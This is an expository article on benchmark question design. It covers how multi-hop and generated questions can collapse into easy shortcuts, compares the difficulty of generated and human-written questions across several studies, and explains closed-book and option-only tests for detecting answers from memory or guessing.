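Long chains also lead to off-topic questions. Without the validator, reviewers flagged 42 of every 100 Level 3 history questions as off topic, compared with 9 for the full system. Even with the validator, they flagged 4 to 6 questions per 100 as impossible to answer from the evidence. The method uses only about 600 tokens (word fragments) per question because the program can reuse a graph. The slowest set, Level 3 biology, took 41 minutes.

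### Why more hops may not make a question harder

A question can contain many facts and still take only one search to answer. Suppose a designer wants the answer to be "the Corvane Bridge" and writes a question with four clues (the counts are invented).

| Clue | Bridges that fit |
|---|---|
| It opened in the 1930s | 900 |
| Engineers closed it in the 1950s | 60 |
| A ferry replaced it for three years | 12 |
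| A survey found that a pier had sunk 11 centimetres | 1 |

The last clue fits only one bridge, so an agent can search for "bridge pier sunk 11 centimetres", find the local history page and ignore the other clues. The designer expects the agent to narrow down the candidates clue by clue.

Changing the last clue to "a pier had sunk by 10 to 20 centimetres" might raise its count to 15, so that only the combination identifies the bridge. The question may still be easy, because the same page contains all four facts and a search combining several clues could return it. To prevent this, the designer would have to take the clues from different pages. Making the clues even vaguer, such as "a bridge that had structural problems in the middle of the century", would leave several correct answers.

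Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, express this mathematically. They wrote questions to train search agents, but the argument applies equally to tests. Let *C* be the set of clues in a question. A subset *P* of *C* is identifying if only the correct answer satisfies every clue in *P*. Let *Q*(*P*) be the smallest number of searches that can verify those clues, using only names and details from the question or from earlier results. The cheapest route to the answer then costs

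*Q*\* = min *Q*(*P*), over all identifying subsets *P*

The minimum covers every route, including those the designer never thought of. For any subset *P*, *Q*(*P*) is at least as large as both *M*(*P*) and *d*(*P*). *M*(*P*) is the number of searches needed to gather the evidence if the agent already knew what to type, and *d*(*P*) is the length of the longest chain of searches in which each needs a detail from the one before. In the Corvane example, the last clue alone is an identifying subset with *M* = *d* = 1, and one search verifies it, so *Q*\* = 1 however many other clues the designer adds. Deng and colleagues call this one-query collapse. Collapse means that a short route exists, though a particular agent may not find it straight away.

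They warn about overly specific clues, clues that share a page, names and exact phrases that an agent can paste into a search, and answers that a model recognises before searching. In one of their examples, four clues point to a year. The clues include a refugee convention, a television network's first regular colour broadcasts and a grappling match. The agent searched only for the broadcasts, got 1951 as its main candidate in the first round, and used the other clues to check it. A model that remembered the date of the convention wouldn't have needed that search.

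Their method, FORT, therefore starts from obscure entities, draws facts from several kinds of source, leaves out intermediate names and replaces exact values with ranges, such as "the second half of the nineteenth century" for 1863. A search agent then attempts each draft question, and the program revises those that the agent solves too easily or can't solve at all. When Deng and colleagues removed these protections one after another, the agent's accuracy rose from 64% to 92%, and the average number of searches in its successful attempts fell from 92 to 31.

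They also found that a long search doesn't prove that a question was hard. On questions from OpenSeeker, another training set, the agent made about 50 searches per successful attempt, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. Much of the remaining effort may have gone into checking an answer it already had.

Vague clues made some questions invalid. Reviewers judged that only 72% of the drafts the agent couldn't solve at first had a single answer, compared with 94% of the drafts that needed no revision. Revising the unsolved drafts raised their share from 72% to 90%.

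*LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a search agent answering a BrowseComp question with six clues about a person. The agent used the common clues to rule out more than 20 candidates, then searched using only the rarest clue, found the person and checked all six clues against separate sources. The paper presents this as real reasoning across sources, and the agent did need judgement to choose that clue. But it could have skipped most of the work by trying the rarest clue first.

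### Earlier findings on multi-hop questions

Researchers found similar shortcuts before search agents existed. *HotpotQA* (2018) introduced a dataset of human-written questions meant to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. It classified 42% of a sample of 100 questions as requiring the reader to identify a linking entity in one paragraph before finding the answer in the other.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether models needed both relevant paragraphs to answer a question. In the standard version of the benchmark, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. The researchers built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine facts from different paragraphs. It scored 67 on F1, a measure out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, while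 the best system at the time scored about 70. People did almost as well without one of the relevant paragraphs, scoring 82 compared with 87 when they had both.

The researchers then examined 100 questions that were supposed to need a linking entity:

- 27 did require more than one hop.
- 35 were easy because of the irrelevant paragraphs. If a question asks for an animal's former name and only one paragraph is about an animal, the reader can go straight to it.
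- 26 contained redundant clues. One asked which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded a certain company. The company had only one founder, so the description was unnecessary.
- 8 were ordinary one-hop questions.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The redundant clues are the closest match to the Corvane example, because choosing better irrelevant paragraphs wouldn't fix them. Min and colleagues also chose irrelevant paragraphs to mislead their model. Its score fell to 47, but rose back to 60 after they trained it on such paragraphs. When the model had to find paragraphs in all of Wikipedia, it scored only 38, partly because the search often missed the relevant ones. The number of hops a question needs therefore depends on the available material as well as the wording.

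*MuSiQue* (2021) responded by building multi-hop questions from one-hop questions. It joins two questions when the answer to one appears in the other, then selects combinations that require the reader to connect the steps. For example, if Ines Marlow designed the Corvane Bridge, "Who designed the Corvane Bridge?" could be joined with "At which college did Ines Marlow teach?" The dataset keeps the component questions and their answers, so researchers can see which step a model got wrong.

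*Demystifying deep search* (2025) argues that even a properly linked question can reveal how to find its answer. A question that asks for "the husband of the stepmother of the brother" of a footballer lists the steps to follow. A question that describes the husband by his job, his career and his wife's politics gives the agent details to match. The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, asks only who the footballer's father is, so the agent has to work out the connections itself.

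WebDetective also tests whether each hop is necessary. A question passes only if Qwen3-235B fails it from memory, answers it when given all the facts in the chain, and fails it again when any one fact is missing. People then check the questions that pass, and the benchmark contains 200 of them. The results depend on the model used, since a model that knew more could supply a missing fact from memory.

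On the open web, such a plain question could be the easiest to answer, because a single search might return the father's name. WebDetective therefore runs in an altered copy of Wikipedia that hides the name of each entity in the chain until the agent has visited the page before it. A benchmark that uses the live web can't hide names, so its designers have to make the question less direct and check that none of its clues leads straight to the answer.

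## Evidence on whether generated questions are easier than human-written ones

Several research teams have compared the difficulty of generated questions with that of human-written questions on similar material, and their results conflict. Generated questions were much easier in one study and harder in another. Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different human-written questions, some of which people had already selected for difficulty.

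### GPT-4 Turbo's versions of two reading tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write its own versions of two reading tests: CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Both give the tested model a Wikipedia passage with each question, so any difficulty has to come from the reasoning rather than from facts available only to the generator.

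Both tests also measure consistency. Suppose a passage says that a storm destroyed everything on the Corvane Bridge except its lamps. An editor rewrites it so that the storm destroyed the lamps too and spared only the railings. The answer to "Could the town still light the bridge?" changes. A model counts as consistent only if it answers correctly for both versions.

The researchers first tried prompts based on the instructions for the original human writers, but few of the resulting questions were valid, meaning that they followed the guidelines. They then wrote new prompts and added filters. The generator wrote eight questions per passage, and the program kept the first one that passed every check by a language model. One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the final CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the final DROP questions valid. The DROP prompt had scored 100% on a trial sample of 16, so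 a small trial can overestimate how well a prompt works.

The edits varied more in quality. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased and removed negations well, but only 53% of its attempts to add a reasoning step to a DROP question were valid.

Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students then compared generated questions and edits with human-written ones. They preferred the generated question in 35.5% of the CondaQA comparisons and the human one in 32.3%. For DROP, the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%, and most of the other comparisons were ties between two good questions. The lead was much larger when counting only generated questions that both the reviewer and the researcher considered valid, at 53.3% to 20.0% for CondaQA. But this restriction favours the generator, because it removes only the generator's failures. Gill and colleagues think reviewers liked the generated material because it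 was simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

To compare difficulty, the researchers had three people answer each valid generated question and kept the questions on which at least two agreed. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and F1, a word-overlap score, for DROP.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
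| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, though Llama barely did on CondaQA. Consistency wasn't always higher. Llama answered correctly for all four versions of a CondaQA passage 51.2% of the time with human-written material and 36.4% with generated material. The paper's results also show small drops in consistency for GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5 on some kinds of edit, although Gill and colleagues call Llama the only exception.

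The CondaQA rankings changed too. GPT-4o rose from last to first in accuracy, and Llama fell from first to last in consistency across all four versions. The DROP rankings stayed the same. Some of the CondaQA changes may be due to chance, because the generated sets had only 44 to 66 questions or groups of questions. With 59 questions, a score near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

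Scores were 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written sample, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it and 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. So the generated questions were about as hard for GPT-4o as DROP normally is. The researchers considered whether the sample was hard because it had more numerical answers than usual, but rejected this explanation because the generated set had even more.

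The original DROP writers also had to produce questions that an earlier reading model, BiDAF, couldn't answer. Gill and colleagues did not require this of GPT-4 Turbo, because they worried it would lead to artificial questions. They also removed ambiguous questions only from the generated set, so faults in the human-written questions may have lowered scores on that set.

The researchers studied only two tests and one generator, and they acknowledge that another model or prompt might do better. They suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions more valid but easier. Searching for a prompt that produces harder questions would mean repeating the checks and collecting new human answers for each prompt tried, and collecting the answers alone had cost $1,744.

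### Comparing scores across twelve datasets

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, took 100 passages from each of 12 datasets that already had human-written questions. Each of 13 generators listed topics in a passage and wrote one question per topic. The researchers then compared models' scores on the generated and human-written questions, without showing the models the source passages.

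Many of the human-written questions, such as "What day was the game played on?", made no sense without the passage, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded most of them to stand alone and added wrong options where needed. The comparison is therefore between generated questions and human-written questions that a model has edited.

The researchers calculated two correlations. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores on the two kinds of question rise and fall together, across all pairs of a model and a dataset. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. For multiple-choice questions:

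| Generator | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.823 | 0.923 |
| Several generators mixed | 0.743 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.578 | 0.797 |
| Phi-4 | 0.349 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.276 | 0.753 |

A high correlation doesn't mean the two sets are equally hard. If every model scored exactly 10 points higher on the generated questions, both correlations would be 1. In fact, models did slightly better on the mixed set than on the human-written questions.

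GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that every model scored close to 100%, so the scores varied too little to match the human results well. The lower rank correlation given earlier for this generator, 0.607, comes from another version of the study. GPT-4.1-mini and Phi-4 both put too much detail into their questions.

Length doesn't reliably predict difficulty, though. In Gill and colleagues' study, the generated CondaQA questions were shorter than the human-written ones (18 words on average, compared with 27) and also easier. Extra detail may help a model that is answering from memory, but in a reading test it may add conditions the model has to work through.

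Majurski and Matuszek report the same findings for questions without answer options. Their Pearson correlations support this, but the mixed set's Spearman correlation fell from 0.907 with answer options to 0.610 without them. A designer who wants open-ended questions therefore can't assume that a generator's questions will rank models as well as they did in multiple choice. Gemma 3 27B did best in the open-ended format, with a Spearman correlation of 0.852.

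The researchers also imitated six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, by having gpt-oss-120b write questions from open textbooks. Models' scores on the generated questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with their scores on the original, and their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.83. A manual check found 111 of 120 questions and answers completely correct. Majurski and Matuszek say the method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

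### YourBench's harder versions of MMLU

Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues (2025) report in *YourBench* that generated questions were consistently harder than the MMLU questions they imitated, and ranked models in exactly the same order. YourBench is an open-source tool that generates tests from any documents the user provides. The researchers used it to imitate seven MMLU subjects, drawing on a few Wikipedia pages for each, and tested eight models on both versions.

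The scores for each subject tell a more mixed story. This table averages them across the eight models.

| Subject | Original MMLU (%) | YourBench version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83.4 | 47.7 |
| World religions | 81.1 | 52.7 |
| Astronomy | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| International law | 79.4 | 77.2 |
| Nutrition | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| Virology | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| Anatomy | 65.6 | 73.2 |

The imitations were harder than the originals overall, but three of the seven were easier. The overall increase in difficulty came almost entirely from social science and world religions. Across the other five subjects, models averaged 70.5% on the imitations and 69.4% on the originals.

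The evidence on rankings is also weaker than a perfect correlation suggests. All eight models are Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024, and some are far stronger than others, which makes them easier to rank. The paper's overall averages don't match its subject scores, but averages recalculated from those scores put the models in the same order on both tests. However, the second- and fourth-ranked models are only 0.5 points apart on the imitations, compared with 5.8 points on the originals, so a different sample of questions could easily have changed their order. For individual subjects, the Pearson correlation between the original and imitation scores was only 0.38.

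Faulty questions could explain part of the difficulty. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the imitation, although their scores on the original ranged from 80% to 92%. Scores would move closer together like this if many questions had wrong gold answers or several acceptable options, because strong models would lose much of their advantage over weaker ones. Questions about details that none of the models knew would also narrow the range.

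Shashidhar and colleagues report that human reviewers judged about 85% of YourBench's questions valid. But those questions came from other documents, and the reviewers judged whether a question was clear, sensible and answerable from its source, not whether the gold answer was right. If 15% of the imitation questions were faulty and models had to guess among four options on them, a model that would otherwise score 90% would score about 80%. A loss that large could account for the overall drop from 73.1% to 64.7%, but not for drops of about 30 points in two subjects.

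The original MMLU may also look easier than it is because models have trained on its questions, which have been public since 2020. This can't be the whole explanation, since that training should have helped models on all seven originals. No model scored above about 56% on the original virology questions, so some of the human-written questions may be faulty too.

### pdfQA: the same filter for both kinds of question

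*pdfQA* (Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same type of difficulty filter to generated and human-written questions. GPT-4.1 wrote 7,655 questions about financial reports, research papers, books and sustainability reports. Each prompt included a target difficulty of simple, medium or complex. Quality filters removed only 20.4% of the questions. The difficulty filter model, GPT-4o-mini, was then given the whole document and answered 67.5% of the remaining questions fully. The researchers conclude that the process mostly produces valid questions but that they "cannot ensure the difficulty".

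They also collected 22,866 human-written questions from nine datasets. The quality filters removed 58% of these, often because a question referred to "the table", which made no sense when asked about a whole document. GPT-4o-mini answered more than 78% of the rest, so before the difficulty filter the human-written questions were, if anything, easier than the generated ones.

After filtering, the order reversed, and five openly available models scored lower on average on the surviving human-written questions than on the generated ones. Wrong gold answers probably don't explain the reversal, because manual checks found 91% of the human-written questions and 88% of the generated ones entirely correct.

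The final comparison was uneven, though. The researchers dropped documents too long for the models, which removed about half of the generated questions but only 11% of the human-written ones. Models do worse on long documents, so the generated set probably lost many of its hardest questions. About two-thirds of the remaining human-written questions came from TAT-QA, a dataset that requires reasoning about financial tables and text and was among the hardest for the models.

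The human-written datasets also varied greatly in difficulty. Among the questions that passed the quality filters, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 57% in a dataset about climate finance and 93% in Natural Questions, which people created from Google searches.

### Why the results differ

These studies suggest that unfiltered generated questions are often about as hard as ordinary human-written ones, but easier than questions that people designed or selected to challenge models. GPT-4 Turbo's DROP questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions and much easier than the special sample. In pdfQA, the filter model solved a somewhat smaller share of the generated questions than of the human-written ones. The YourBench results fit this pattern in five subjects, but the questions in the other two need to be checked for faults.

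How hard it is to write a difficult question also depends on whether the tested model can see the source. A generator can easily stump a model without the source by asking about an obscure detail. When the tested model has the passage, as in CondaQA, the generator has to think of a difficult inference, which is a different skill. Results from one kind of test are therefore weak evidence about the other.

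Models also differ in how well they write questions, as Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1-mini show, and a more capable model doesn't always write better ones. The choice of topic can matter more than the choice of writer, as AutoBencher's search for hard topics showed.

A fair comparison would use the same passages, difficulty filter and gold-answer check for generated and human-written questions. The human-written questions would also be new, so that no model could have trained on them. None of these four studies meets all these conditions. Memorisation would make old human-written questions look easier, so it can't explain why models did worse on the human-written questions in Gill and colleagues' study, but it could partly explain the opposite result in YourBench.

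### Newer generators

The generators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Several later studies compare newer models with human writers, but they mainly report quality ratings, not whether models could answer the questions.

- In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol built scientific benchmarks that received higher average ratings than human-made ones in every domain. The judges were the same two models.
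- *CHIMERA* (2026) compared maths and physics problems by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the generated problems higher on average.
- *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) found that model judges rated generated questions slightly above real ones from the SAT, the US college admission test. It warns that generated questions may simply match the style that the judges prefer.

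These ratings are similar to the preferences of Gill and colleagues' reviewers, who often favoured questions that turned out to be easier, so the ratings aren't evidence that newer generators write harder questions.

Models also seem to be poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to predict the difficulty of real questions from a large reading and writing exam. All of them struggled to identify the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for students. The paper suggests that more capable models treat most questions as easy, so it advises caution when asking a model to write questions at a particular difficulty level.

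A model asked to write hard questions may not rate them as hard afterwards. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems meant to be "Hard", then labelled 384 of them "Medium". This doesn't show that the problems were of medium difficulty, because GPT-4o also labelled most real hard problems "Easy". Testing models on the questions is a better way to measure difficulty than relying on the generator's label.

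Even the latest models can build benchmarks that separate models poorly. *EvalBuilder* (2026) had frontier models construct efficient benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks it examined shrank the differences between models' scores to less than half their proper size, and another greatly exaggerated the differences and ranked the models badly.

### Do generators do better on their own questions?

If a developer tests a model on questions that the model wrote itself, the score may be too high. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this with seven generators. They used BenchMaker, a question-generation method unrelated to the similarly named BenchMarker toolkit, to create tests of mathematics and language understanding. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the researchers compared each model with a group of reference models:

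self-bias = (*A* / *R*) on the model's own questions − (*A* / *R*) on human-written questions

Here *A* is the model's accuracy and *R* is the average accuracy of the reference models. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own questions, where the reference models average 60%, and matches their average on human-written questions. Its self-bias is 66/60 − 1, or 0.1. The average self-bias across the seven generators was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

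Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible causes separately:

1. To measure the effect of style, they had each model reword human-written questions, then tested it on them.
2. To measure the effect of subject matter, they had another model, o3-mini, reword each generator's questions and supply new gold answers.
3. To measure the effect of wrong gold answers, they had each model supply the answers to human-written questions, then tested it against those answers.

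Wrong gold answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the gold answer tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the program marks the repeated mistake as correct.

These generators worked without retrieved documents. A generator that takes its answer from a source text should make fewer mistakes of this kind, so its advantage on its own questions is probably smaller, although it could misunderstand the text and hold the same wrong belief when tested. Gill and colleagues' results fit this explanation. People supplied their gold answers, and GPT-4 Turbo did not gain unusually much from questions it had written. Of the five models' improvements, its was the third largest on DROP and the second smallest on CondaQA.

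The advantage grows when the generator also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation into English, in four languages with relatively little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model ranked itself first overall when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

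When an independent program scored the translations, each model still ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on those of the other two. When the models also did the grading, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. The researchers attribute part of it to repetitive writing, which is easier to translate for the model that produced it. The results may not apply to factual questions in English, where models write more varied text. Graders also have less room for favouritism when marking a short factual answer than when marking a translation.

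Mixing questions from several generators reduces self-bias. Yuan and colleagues had the generators share topics, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to reconsider their own. They combined the questions, giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with those of the combined set. Across their experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The extra steps used about 30% more tokens.

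Mixing generators made the comparison between models fairer but left most of the wrong gold answers in place. In mathematics, the proportion of correct gold answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, according to o3-mini.

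## Testing whether a model can answer from memory or by guessing

A filter model that answers a draft question correctly in a closed-book test, without the source text or a search tool, may have recalled the answer or guessed it. Separate tests can help tell which.

### Running a closed-book test

A careful version has five steps.

1. Choose two or more filter models from different developers. They should be at least as strong as the models that the benchmark will test, because a weaker model misses facts that a stronger one knows.
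2. Give each model the question alone, let it reason, and tell it to make its best guess.
3. Ask each question ten times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary. For multiple choice, shuffle the options each time.
4. Have a grader compare each answer with the gold answer, allowing for other names and spellings.
5. Remove the item if any filter model is right five or more times, and record the counts for every item.

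Published benchmarks differ on whether to tell the model to guess. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a closed-book prompt that requests a "best educated guess", while *RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents remember long case files, instructs models to abstain unless they are confident. If a model abstains, the check can miss partial knowledge that a model can use when it is free to guess in the actual test. Requesting a guess does little harm for open questions, because an item that a model often guesses correctly is too easy anyway. In multiple choice, it leads to some good items being removed because the model guessed correctly by luck.

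Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall obscure facts. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on BrowseComp closed-book, but the model answered with reasoning disabled, so the figure is probably too low.

### How many attempts, and what threshold

Let *p* be a filter model's true solve rate on an item, meaning the share of correct answers it would give over a very large number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the item survives ten of them, with removal at five or more correct, is

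P(survive) = Σ C(10, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 4

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of ten. The table compares this rule with a single attempt and with a strict rule that removes an item after any success in ten.

| True solve rate | Survives one attempt | Survives ten, removal at five or more | Survives ten, removal at one or more |
|---|---|---|---|
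| 0.1 | 90% | 99.8% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 17% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.6% | Almost never |

Repeated attempts make the result depend less on luck, but they don't make the test stricter for every item. At a solve rate of 0.6, the five-or-more rule reduces the share of items that survive from 40% with a single attempt to 17%. At a solve rate of 0.4, items survive the rule slightly more often than they survive a single attempt.

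Suppose a draft benchmark has 500 items that the filter model never solves and 500 that it solves 60% of the time, and the designer removes items the model solves in at least half of its attempts. After one attempt per item, about 700 items remain, and the same model would score about 17% on them if it tried again. After ten attempts per item, about 583 remain, and it would score about 9%. The model's score on the remaining items during filtering is lower than this because the designer selected them for its failures, so a fair estimate requires a fresh run.

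The right threshold depends on how likely a model is to be right by luck. With four options, the strict rule would remove 94% of the questions that a model knows nothing about, while the five-or-more rule would remove 8%. For a question like "How far had the northern pier of the Corvane Bridge sunk?", a lucky answer is rare, so the strict rule makes more sense. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of questions about images, had four models attempt each question ten times without the image, and counted a question as answerable if a model was right more than five times. That threshold removes only 2% of the questions on which a model guesses among four options, but it keeps 37% of those that a model gets right 60% of the time. *MMMU-Pro* also raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%.

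### Requiring two models to agree

Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HEUREKABENCH*, remove a question only if two models can both answer it. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can analyse data from single-cell biology and reach the conclusions of published studies. A language model drafted two multiple-choice and two open questions for each of 41 findings that the researchers had reproduced, about 82 of each kind. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted every question, and the researchers dropped a multiple-choice question if both models were right and an open question if both scored above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. After a manual check for invented content, duplicates and claims the researchers hadn't reproduced, 50 of each kind remained.

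This rule always keeps a question that only one of the two models can answer, so an agent built on that model can skip the data analysis. It also keeps many questions by chance. If one model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and the other 30%, both are right on a single attempt only 27% of the time, so the rule keeps the question 73% of the time. But it drops few good questions. When both models guess among four options, it drops about 6% of questions, whereas a rule that dropped a question when either model was right would drop 44%.

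The filter may also have missed open questions that a model could answer from memory. The grading instructions for the finished benchmark give full credit for a fact only if the answer ties it to numbers or labels from the dataset. A model that remembers a paper's conclusion but cites no data would score about 2. If the researchers used the same instructions for filtering, they would have counted accurate recall as failure. They chose papers from 2024 and 2025 to limit recall, but acknowledge that this only partly reduces the risk.

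A designer with three filter models can remove every question that at least two of them answer correctly. *RECON* removed 190 of 1,604 questions this way. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applied the same rule to a reading test with the passages deleted, but all three of its filter models came from Google. Qwen3-8B, a small model from another developer that was not used in the filtering, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without the passages, compared with 25% for guessing. An outside model's score is more informative than the filter models' own scores because the filtering lowers theirs.

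*OenoBench*, the wine benchmark, filters questions at its first three difficulty levels with progressively stronger models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7. It skips this closed-book test at the hardest level because its designers expect expert questions to need the source. But the test is meant to check that expectation, and designers are most likely to misjudge what a strong model remembers when the facts are obscure.

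### Asking a model what it knows before writing the question

A closed-book test is run after the questions have been generated, so the work of generating any question it removes is wasted. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier sign that a question would be removed. They generated multi-hop questions for training search agents, starting each question from one entity, and tested three models on 300 questions each. They also had each model write a short factual brief about the starting entity, then checked the brief's claims against the web.

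Kimi-K3 answered 81% of the questions from memory when at least three-quarters of its claims about the starting entity proved correct, and 46% when fewer than a quarter did. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 46% and 28%. Each model had its own set of questions, so the two models' rates aren't directly comparable.

Checking a brief takes many model calls and searches, so Liu and colleagues tried asking the model whether it was familiar with the entity, which was 9 to 20 times faster. The model's reply was informative but far from reliable. Kimi-K3 answered 57% of the questions whose starting entity it had marked as unfamiliar, perhaps because it recognized other entities in the chain. A designer can use the quick check to choose entities, but still has to test the finished questions.

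### Guessing from the options

A model that gets a multiple-choice question right may have recognised the answer from the options. To test for this, the designer hides the question and shows only the options.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this test on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that could be relevant to bioweapons. Guessing would score 25%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or about 32%. If they had guessed independently, they would all have been right on only about 20 questions. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, so much of the models' success requires no knowledge of biology. The models probably hadn't just memorised the test either, since Llama 3.3's reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before the test's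 release.

The researchers also trained their own models, and for some of them they removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. The table shows how an ordinary model and a strictly filtered one scored when given both the questions and the options.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
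| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

The filtered model was trained on little text about the subject, yet it scored almost twice the chance rate on the guessable questions. The full test would therefore overestimate its knowledge of dangerous biology. Knowledge still helped, because the unfiltered model scored 24 points higher on the same questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried a format in which the model is given the question without the list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and took the most probable as its answer. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer. In this format, the filtered models scored at about the chance rate.

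### A filter that worked for one model and failed for the next

A stronger model may still be able to guess answers that these models can't. Ovcharov (2026) studied this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal-court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to make "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the first phrase without reading the question.

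Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's answer options eight times, in random order and without the question, and removed the item if Haiku was right five or more times. This would happen by chance for 2.7% of items. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

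Most of the weaker models stayed close to chance. Almost every model could easily guess the removed items, so the filter did remove flawed items, but it missed too many to protect the benchmark against the strongest models.

A model's habits can imitate this fault. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, but only because it chose option A 92% of the time and A happened to be correct in 29% of the items. Ovcharov corrects for this by subtracting the score that the habit alone would earn,

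habit = Σ *qⱼ kⱼ*

where *qⱼ* is how often the model picks position *j* and *kⱼ* is how often the correct answer is there. Llama's habit would earn 28.7%, which leaves almost nothing to explain. GPT-5.6's would earn 25.0%, which leaves 26.5 percentage points.

Another method is to place the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say will average exactly 25%, however strong its preference for one position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% when the correct answer came first and 65% when it came last. Its average was about 36%, so it favoured the last option but also used some information from the options.

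The exam had been public since July 2024, so the strongest models might have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. An examiner had made up that option, so a model couldn't work it out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, which suggests that it had seen some of the exam. But it was no better at guessing the answers to those questions than to the other questions. Ovcharov found no evidence that memory explained the high scores, though he couldn't settle the question without an equally strong model with older training data.

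Repairing the options is difficult. When Ovcharov had the wrong options rewritten, the score without the questions fell to 16.8%. This is below chance, which is also a flaw, because a model could beat chance by avoiding the option that looked most plausible. By contrast, models could not guess the answers in LEXam, another set of law questions, because its options only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii".

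Balepur and colleagues do not object to a model answering correctly without seeing the question if it has worked out what the question was. The model's version can be worded differently, as long as someone who could answer it could probably answer the original.

### Guessing from the wording or from general expectations

Open questions have no options to hide, but a designer can test for guessing by replacing a real name with an invented one. The earlier question "How did traffic cross at Corvane while the bridge was shut?" uses an invented place that no model has read about, so a model that answers "by ferry" must have guessed. If a question is about a real bridge and the model still gives the gold answer after the name is replaced, it doesn't need to remember anything about that bridge to answer.

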